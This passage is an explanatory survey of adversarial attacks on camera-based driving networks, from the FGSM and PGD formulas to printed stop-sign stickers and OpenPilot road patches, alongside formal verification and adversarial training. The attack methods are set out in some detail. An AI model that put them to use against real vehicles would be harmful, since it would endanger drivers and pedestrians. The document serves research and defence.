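# Adversarial perturbations of camera images in autonomous driving, and the formal verification of image-based perception

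## How a vehicle steers by camera, and what testing and proof can show

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes the network's output wrong. In autonomous driving, the input is usually a camera image, and the output is an estimate of where the lane runs, how far away the next vehicle is or what a road sign means. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can make the output wrong. Researchers have made adversarial images since 2013, and since about 2017 they have had programs that can prove some small networks safe against them.

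The problem is harder for a vehicle than for photo labelling, because a wrong output moves a heavy vehicle and the movement changes what the camera records next. Many of the central experiments use a taxiing aircraft instead of a car. The task is still lane keeping, because the aircraft must stay in the middle of a marked strip using images alone.

### From the camera to the wheels and back

OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the version from late 2019, which processes a camera frame every 50 milliseconds. The system first crops the frame to the road surface, producing an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high. A neural network, called the perception network, turns this image into three curves that represent the left lane line, the right lane line and a driving path. A controller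 then computes the steering angle that best follows the path at the current speed. The system turns the steering towards that angle 100 times a second, by at most 0.25° each time. As the car moves, the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place.

The aircraft version is simpler. In the system that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built, a camera on the right wing takes one image a second. Preprocessing cuts away the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the colour image to a grey one of 8 by 16 pixels. The perception network estimates the distance d from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. The controller is a single line of arithmetic that gives the rudder command r:

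r = 0.015 d + 0.008 θ

Some designs drop the separate controller. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained one network to turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, which it issues 30 times a second. They found that recordings of human driving were not enough, because people mostly stay near the middle of the lane. The recordings hold few images from a car that has strayed, so a network trained on them alone lets the car drift slowly off the road. They therefore added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with the steering command that would bring the car back.

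All three designs form a closed loop, in which an image leads to a command, the command moves the vehicle, and the movement determines the next image.

The network inside the loop is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and sets any negative result to zero. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

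zᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where z₀ is the image as a list of pixel values, and the weights W and offsets b are numbers that training has fixed. The operation max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer normally omits it, so that the output can be negative (a turn to the left, say). Take one unit with two input pixels, weights 2 and −3 and offset −0.1. Pixel values of 0.6 and 0.2 give 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the unit passes on 0.5. Raise the second pixel to 0.5 and the sum falls to −0.4, so the unit passes on zero. The aircraft network has 32 such units. Bojarski's steering network has about 250,000 trained parameters.

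### Pixel budgets and local robustness

A perturbation is whatever someone or something adds to the image. An adversary may choose it, or it may come from dirt, low sun or sensor noise. To prove anything about perturbations one has to say how large they may be, and the usual measure is the infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel:

‖x̃‖∞ = max |x̃ᵢ|, over all pixels i

Here x̃ is the perturbation, and the pixel budget δ is the upper limit on this norm, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 0.03 comes to 0.03 × 255 = 7.65, or seven whole grey levels up or down. A mid-grey pixel at 128 may end up between 121 and 135, a change few people would notice.

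The budget applies to every pixel at once, and each pixel can change independently of the others. For the aircraft's 128 pixels, the permitted images form a 128-dimensional box. This box has 2¹²⁸ corners, or about 3 × 10³⁸, where every pixel is at one end of its range, and these alone are too many to test one at a time. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the infinity norm lets the limit be written as a set of linear inequalities, which verification programs handle well.

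A per-pixel budget describes some real attacks poorly, however. Sato and colleagues designed dirty-looking road patches that steer a car out of its lane. In their default setting, the patches changed pixel values by about 0.03 on average and by at most 0.20, or 51 grey levels. A proof for a budget of 0.03 would not cover such a patch, even though its average change is about that size. The budget also applies to whichever image the analyst chooses. Julian and colleagues perturbed the shrunken 8 by 16 image, in which each pixel is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a block of 256, so their δ does not translate directly into a change at the camera's sensor.

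With a budget fixed, local robustness is easy to write down. For a network f with a single number as output, and one particular image x, it requires that

if ‖x̃‖∞ ≤ δ, then |f(x + x̃) − f(x)| < ε

This means that no perturbation within the budget moves the output by ε or more. For a network that sorts images into classes, such as types of road sign, the correct class must keep the highest score throughout the box.

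The definition of robustness compares the network's output with its own output on the clean image, not with the correct output. A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image is therefore perfectly robust, but it would fail to steer around a bend. The definition also applies to only one image at a time, so robustness around a thousand test photographs guarantees nothing about images outside the boxes around them.

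### One misread frame, and twenty

Three easily confused claims about perturbations need different evidence. A single altered image is enough to show that a perturbation can make the network misread an image. Showing that a series of misread images can make the vehicle crash requires a run of the whole loop. Showing that no permitted series can cause a crash takes more than any number of safe runs.

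Much of the literature on attacks examined only whether the system misread an image, not how the vehicle then behaved. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving and found that they generally did not evaluate the whole system. They explain that a misreading may do no harm because the missed object may still be too far away to matter, or because the software that tracks objects from frame to frame may compensate for the missed detection.

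Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detection would make a car run the sign. They printed signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four object detectors found the sign at each distance. They then used those detection rates to simulate a car with a complete tracking, planning and control system, driving at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign under any of the attacks.

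Distance explains the gap. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres away, one of the attacked signs was still detected in 90.4% of frames, more than enough for the tracker to pick it up in time. The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It matches the average miss rate over nine distance bands, but the average for a clean sign is about 66%, because that detector found neither sign beyond 20 metres. The car is still vulnerable, though. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack to account for the car's braking distance and the size of the sign at each range, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

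So a network can fail badly on single images while the vehicle still drives safely. But a harmless single frame doesn't show that the loop is safe, because a steering limit can keep even an extreme error from moving the car far in one frame. OpenPilot limits steering changes to 0.25° per control step, or 1.25° per camera frame. If the network misreads one frame so badly that the controller demands a 90° turn, the steering moves only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 miles per hour this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. To leave its lane, the car would have to shift 735 millimetres on a highway, or 285 on a narrower local road.

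Now let the error last. The steering turns another 1.25° in every frame, and if sideways acceleration grows in proportion to the steering angle, frame n adds n² × 0.3 millimetres: the angle is n times as large, and the car keeps the sideways speed it has already picked up. After N frames the shift is

0.3 mm × (1² + 2² + … + N²)

For twenty frames, or one second of driving, the sum of squares is 2,870 and the shift is about 860 millimetres. That puts the car out of its lane on either kind of road, and fourteen frames would be enough on the local road. This is a rough upper figure that ignores tyre slip, but it is consistent with the results of Sato and colleagues, who optimised their patches over whole sequences of frames. In their simulations, built from real driving recordings, the car crossed the lane boundary after 0.9 seconds on average.

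A test of one image gives the same result in both cases. It shows that the network can misread that frame, but not how long the error will last or what the car will do meanwhile.

Passing the robustness test also doesn't show that a vehicle is safe. Imagine a lane-position network that is accurate on clean images and whose estimate provably never moves by more than 1 metre under perturbation. Its controller, like the aircraft's, steers until the estimate reads zero. A perturbation that holds the estimate 1 metre to one side makes the vehicle settle 1 metre off centre. That wouldn't matter on a wide taxiway, but on the highway described above, the car would cross the line even though every image along the way met the robustness requirement. Julian and colleagues state that robustness alone cannot determine what level of perturbation a system can safely tolerate.

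The control loop creates a further difficulty because early errors can push the vehicle off its usual line, where the camera records scenes it would otherwise never have recorded. A proof of robustness that covers only images close to those from normal driving therefore leaves out many of the images that precede a crash.

### Searching for failures and proving there are none

Falsification means running a system under many disturbances to find one that makes it break a stated safety rule. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish it from formal verification, which tries to prove the system safe against all disturbances. One confirmed failure shows that the simulated system is unsafe. If the search finds no failure, confidence grows with the number of runs but never amounts to a proof. In a small example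 from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions all stayed on the runway and converged towards its centre. These runs support the claim that the controller is safe, but they don't test any other trajectory.

Falsification can treat the vehicle as a black box, running it and observing its behavior without using its inner workings. A proof needs a white box, which for a neural network means access to the weights, because the proof works through the arithmetic of the layers. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when it is too complex to reason about explicitly, so engineers may have every weight of a very large network and still have to test it from the outside.

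A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove the property that every input in the set produces an output meeting the condition. It can report that the property holds, report that it is violated (often with a counterexample, an input from the set that violates it), or stop without an answer. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the program reports that it holds. A complete verifier also always reaches an answer and never reports a violation that does not exist.

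Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they enclose the possible outputs in a range that is too wide. Suppose a steering output must stay within 3° either way, and its true values stay within 2°. If the verifier can establish only that they stay within 4°, it cannot confirm the property even though the property is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never reached a conclusion would be sound. A sound verifier's practical value depends on how often it reaches an answer and how long it takes.

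Proving a whole drive safe requires more than a verified network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of the closed loop in a form that, with some symbols changed, reads

next s = s + (F(s) + B u(g(s, z)) + w) Δt

The vehicle's state s (such as its position and speed) and the outside conditions z (such as the lighting) determine an image g(s, z). The neural controller u turns the image into a command, and B describes how that command acts on the vehicle. F is the motion the vehicle would have without the command, w is a disturbance to the motion, and Δt is the length of the step. Starting from a set of states, the verifier computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step, for all permitted z and w, then repeats this for each later step. The vehicle avoids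 a crash if none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state.

The answer can again be inconclusive, because the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states into cells and mark each cell as falsified, verified or unresolved. A falsified cell contains at least one starting state from which they found a crash. In an unresolved cell, they found no crash but could not prove the cell safe.

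The weak point is g, because a controller's weights are known but no formula gives the image that a real camera will deliver at a given spot in a given light. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) still described closed-loop verification as working for controllers that take a few numbers as input but not scaling to images. Akinwande and colleagues, like several groups before them, replaced the camera with a trained image generator. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but it holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the generator matches the camera.

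## The first adversarial images, and why such images exist

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it a wrong label. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the perturbation x̃ that solves

minimise ‖x̃‖₂, subject to f(x + x̃) = l, with every pixel of x + x̃ between 0 and 1

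Here ‖x̃‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It measures the perturbation as a whole, whereas the pixel budget δ limits the change to each pixel separately. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for label l. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is small when the network gives l a high probability.

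The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 grey levels. They also built a car detector and made it miss cars that it had recognised in the unaltered images.

The pattern of a perturbation matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations chosen to cause errors brought a small network's accuracy down to zero, though they averaged only about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

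Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether the perturbations were specific to one training run. They trained two networks with the same architecture on separate halves of the digits. Perturbations made for one network raised the other's error rate to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, the second network misread 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% with noise. This effect of one network's perturbations on another is called transfer.

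They also computed, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. By this calculation, a tiny change to the image could alter the output enormously, but the limits are only upper bounds and do not show that such a change exists. A small product would have ruled it out, and verifiers use the same idea with much tighter bounds.

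### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets, too rare for random sampling to find but scattered so densely that almost every image is near one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that requires only a weighted sum.

Suppose the output is w·x, each pixel value times its weight, added up. A perturbation x̃ shifts the output by w·x̃. Each pixel contributes most when it changes by the whole budget in the direction of its weight's sign, so the worst perturbation is x̃ = δ·sign(w), and the shift is

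δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = δ × n × m

where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. For a unit with two input pixels and weights 2 and −3, a budget of 0.03 allows a shift of 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. Random noise does much worse because its contributions mostly cancel. If every pixel moves by δ up or down at random, and all weights have size m, the typical shift is only δ × m × √n. With a budget of 0.03 and weights of size 0.01, the two kinds of change compare as follows (one value per pixel).

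| Image | Pixels | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft, 8 × 16 | 128 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| OpenPilot's road image, 512 × 256 | 131,072 | 39 | 0.11 |
| Full camera frame, 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,073,600 | 622 | 0.43 |

The right-hand columns exaggerate the growth somewhat, because weights usually shrink as images get larger. Otherwise, ordinary scenes would produce huge outputs. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, starting from about 0.09 for the aircraft's image, the worst shift from changing each pixel by at most seven grey levels still rises from 0.34 for that image to 11 for the road image and 43 for the full frame.

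A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but a ReLU network behaves like one as long as no unit switches on or off. The weights of that local sum are given by the gradient, which records how fast the result changes with each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore took one step along the signs of the gradient of the loss J:

x̃ = δ × sign(∇ₓJ)

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas Szegedy's search needed a long optimisation. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That budget is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily. In their main example with a photograph, a budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label.

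The same experiments are evidence against the idea that adversarial images lie in scattered pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, the network misclassified it over a continuous range of distances. A perturbation therefore only has to point in roughly the right direction, which would explain why it often works on a second network with similar weights. When a deep network and a linear one both misclassified the same altered digit in their test, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

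### Stronger attacks, and attacks without the weights

The one-step method takes one long step along a gradient that is accurate only near the starting image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so a budget sixteen times as large helped the attacker very little.

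Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and computes a new gradient after each. With step length α, the update is

next x = clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓJ))

where "clip" returns any pixel that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel with an original value of 0.500, a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.0075. The attack starts at a random point in the permitted range, say 0.520. If the gradient is positive, the pixel moves to 0.5275. Another positive gradient would take it to 0.535, which is outside the budget, so it stops at 0.530. By then the other pixels have moved too and some ReLUs may have switched, so the next gradient may be negative and take the pixel back to 0.5225.

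The attacker repeats this for all pixels together, then often starts again from another random point. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with five restarts.

Both methods need the network's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute network on similar data, attack that, and rely on the perturbations transferring to the target. Transfer attacks also exposed a weakness in early defences. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks that had trained on one-step attacks and then resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. This happened because of gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient near each image unreliable for finding harmful perturbations but does not remove them. An attacker could still find them by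 using another network.

The other black-box method is to query the system. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, runs the network and notes how the output changes, which gives one entry of the gradient. The aircraft's image would need 128 runs, plus one on the unaltered image. OpenPilot's road image would need 131,072, which at 20 frames a second takes about 1.8 hours for one gradient and almost four days for 50 PGD steps. Practical query attacks save time by changing many pixels at once, at random, and keeping a change only if it helps. A steering network suits these attacks because its output is a number that responds to small changes in the image, whereas a classifier that reports only a label shows the attacker no effect until the label changes.

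### Rival explanations

Excess linearity explains why a one-step attack works and why plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too. It also fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, who trained linear digit classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, which reduce the sum of |w|. As the penalty grew, the average distortion needed to fool the classifiers rose from 0.062 to 0.14, and the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

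However, training on adversarial images makes networks built from the same nearly linear units much harder to fool, so the units alone cannot be the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that a deep network can represent a function that resists adversarial images, but that ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces large weights in some directions rather than others, a question that Stevinson and colleagues set out to answer.

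Another explanation comes from high-dimensional geometry. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues replaced photographs with points on two concentric spheres and trained a network to tell which sphere a point lay on. In a common version of the task, the radii are 1 and 1.3. On a sphere in d dimensions, a random point typically lies only about 1/√d above or below the equator, whichever direction is called "up", so when d is large, almost the whole surface is close to the equator.

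Suppose a network errs on one point in a thousand of the inner sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single round cap, a fact that *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also uses for this data. The edge of that cap lies about 3.1/√d above the equator. In 500 dimensions, a typical point therefore has an error within about 0.14 of it, although two random points are about 1.41 apart and the outer sphere is 0.3 away. In 131,072 dimensions, the distance falls below 0.01. On this data, even a very low error rate leaves an error close to most points, and the only defence is to make errors rarer still. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended this kind of result to images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and to class boundaries of any shape, provided a class takes up enough of the space.

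The argument is weakest at that proviso, because real photographs fill a tiny, structured part of the space of all pixel patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that the geometric results are a warning and probably do not explain practical adversarial images by themselves. Even the spheres can be classified perfectly and robustly, by measuring a point's distance from the centre and comparing it with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a nearly perfect robust classifier for this data, though standard network training had failed to find one. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that digit classifiers could be more robust without making fewer errors on clean images, so those networks had not reached any limit that geometry may set.

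Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the label remains positive after an adversary has perturbed every image in the most damaging way. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Training for accuracy will use both kinds of feature, because both predict the label.

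They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, chose another class such as "cat", and perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on such images classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. It could not have learned what a cat looks like from the visible dogs, so the perturbations must have contained real information about cats.

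In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a substantially robust network. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

The relabelling result is hard to dismiss, but it does not explain every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a construction by Nakkiran whose perturbations teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are "useful", arguing that truly useful features should also be enough on their own for learning good general representations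 of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts that the features exist but argues that many are fragments of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset.

More recent work looks for the cause inside the network, in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, and with too few dimensions the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An adversary can activate many features together so that their interference adds up, as small pixel changes do in Goodfellow's sum. If fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and the adversary raises each by 0.1, the target's activation changes by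 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to choose the class with the most evidence in the input. They narrowed a middle layer to force the classes to share dimensions. The resulting interference predicted the best attack, and PGD found almost the same one. The similarity between the two directions was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

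The account also predicts when attacks transfer between networks, because correlations in the training data constrain how a network arranges its features. When Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks on uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed from run to run and 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated data, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers was weaker. In one attack on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, making a truck pass for a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between the predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the classifier had two dimensions for the ten classes, but fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, although attacks still succeeded. Interference in the final layer therefore explains little of the pattern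 when there are enough dimensions for every class. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, increasing superposition generally increased vulnerability, and training on attacks reduced superposition. They then examined ResNet18, a mid-sized photograph classifier, using a second network that estimates which features are active. In ResNet18's last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in such a network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

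These explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. The weighted sum explains the size of the effect, whatever the weights represent. Non-robust features and superposition could each explain why training produces such weights, and Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition would also produce the relabelling result. There is good evidence that each of the three contributes, but no experiment has shown that any one of them accounts for most of a large vision network's vulnerability.

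### What adversarial training achieves, and what it costs

Adversarial training replaces the clean training images with attacked ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work follows, in which training looks for the weights that minimise

average over images of [ max J(x + x̃, y), over all ‖x̃‖∞ ≤ δ ]

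For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

The first results were encouraging. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step attacks into the training of their digit network, and its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its accuracy on clean digits also improved slightly. Training on random noise of the same size still left error rates of 86 to 90% under attack.

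Robustness has come with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. RobustBench publicly ranks defended networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with undefended ones. The most robust model on each of three benchmarks scored as follows.

| Benchmark | Pixel budget δ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy below best undefended model |
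|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.031 (8 grey levels) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.031 (8 grey levels) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.016 (4 grey levels) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 points |

On ImageNet, changes of four grey levels can still make the best defended model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The true share may be higher, because AutoAttack searches for harmful perturbations and may have missed some.

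Part of the gap in the last column comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared models only with undefended networks of the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The defended models' average clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. But the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so as of July 2026 the ranking shows little about more recent defences.

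Ilyas and colleagues would expect robustness to reduce accuracy, because a robust network has to give up features that predict the label. Gorton and Lewis would expect the same, because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more images. The attacks were random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, none of which used gradients, so these gains may not carry over to gradient-based attacks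 such as PGD.

### From class labels to a steering angle

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, whereas a lane-keeping network outputs a number, such as a steering angle or a distance from the centreline. The linear explanation carries over most directly, because a weighted sum is already a number and needs no class boundary. For a deep network f, as long as few units switch, the largest change in output is roughly

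δ × (sum over all pixels of |∂f/∂xᵢ|)

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with pixel i. Suppose the estimate of lane position must not move by more than 1 metre under a budget of 0.03. The sum must then stay below 1/0.03, or about 33 metres. With the aircraft's 128 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white may move the estimate by 26 centimetres on average. With the 131,072 pixels of OpenPilot's road image, it may move it by only a quarter of a millimetre.

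The attack also becomes simpler, because an attacker who wants to push a vehicle to the left can follow the gradient of the steering output, without a loss function or target label. Adversarial training needs little change, since squared error can replace the classification loss. But the RobustBench percentages don't measure how many degrees or metres a defended steering network would still be off.

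The geometric theorems are about misclassified points, so they apply to a steering network only if a threshold defines which outputs count as wrong, such as an error of more than 1 metre. Even then, they depend on the same doubtful assumption about how images are distributed. The idea of non-robust features can also apply to steering angles, because a faint pattern can correlate with a bend in the road, but the relabelling experiment tested only classes.

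Superposition has some direct support as an explanation for networks that output continuous values. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis output 100 such values, and the attacks on them aimed to increase the squared error, much as an attack on a distance estimate would. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlaps between classes in the final layer. These overlaps cannot occur in a network with a single output, although features in its earlier layers can still interfere with one another.

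Because a steering network's output is continuous, even a weak perturbation can count as a successful attack. Half the perturbation budget still produces roughly half the shift, whereas a perturbation too weak to flip a sign's label leaves a classifier's answer unchanged. In a closed loop, small shifts in the same direction can add up from one frame to the next.

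## Altered road signs, from laboratory stickers to commercial cars

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixel values in an image file. Someone at the roadside cannot edit the file but can alter an object that the camera records, such as a road sign. Much of the alteration can be lost when the camera captures it, so a weakness that researchers find by changing pixels may or may not matter on the road.

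### What a printed pattern has to survive

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed the obstacles to physical attacks on road signs. The distance and angle of the sign change as the car approaches. Light and weather vary, and the lens may be dirty. The attacker controls the sign but not the background. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a change too faint for the camera's sensor never reaches the network.

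Distance weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, one centimetre of the sign spans about 1.7 pixels at 10 metres. At 50 metres it spans a third of a pixel, so each pixel averages about nine one-centimetre squares. If those squares alternate between slightly too light and slightly too dark, the changes nearly cancel, and the network receives an image of an almost unaltered sign.

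The pattern also has to work in many consecutive images. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 50 metres before the sign in 3.7 seconds, and a camera that takes 20 frames a second records about 75 images in that time.

The usual answer is expectation over transformation, a method that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. The attacker no longer optimises the pattern for one image but for the average over many randomly varied views:

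minimise the average, over random views T, of J(f(T(x + x̃)), l)

Here x is the clean surface of the object, x̃ is the change to it, and T is a random mixture of rotation, distance, lighting and similar effects. J is again the loss for the wrong label l. Suppose one pattern raises the wrong label's score by 5 when the camera faces the sign but lowers it by 4 from the side, while another raises it by 2 in both views. The first pattern works better in a single frontal photograph, but it averages only 0.5 over the two views, compared with 2 for the second, so the search selects the second.

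The method also works on solid objects if T includes the rendering of a 3D shape. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same principle to full-size road signs. They averaged over real photographs of signs in different conditions as well as simulated variations, because simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the changes to the sign's surface, and in some versions to a few black and white stickers that passers-by might take for graffiti.

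The researchers ran a white-box attack on two sign classifiers they had built themselves. One classified 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier output one particular wrong sign, a speed limit of 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one.

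For the stationary tests, they photographed the altered signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60° to the side. For the moving tests, they mounted a phone in a car, drove towards the sign from about 75 metres at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Successes in stationary photographs | Success rate in frames from the moving car |
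|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

These rates are high for a pattern that had to survive printing, driving and a phone camera. But the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification, and a car cannot do that. When they cropped less exactly, the stickers produced the intended speed limit in 70% of cases with the American classifier and 60% with the German one. The classifiers still misclassified the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Some of the successes were narrow. In one close photograph, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 39% and "stop" 30%.

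### The objection from moving cars

A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that printed perturbations would not fool a detector in a moving car. They altered pictures of stop signs to defeat YOLO, a widely used detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. With one attack that changed pixels by up to 51 grey levels, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones from half a metre away. From 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the perturbation no longer had an effect.

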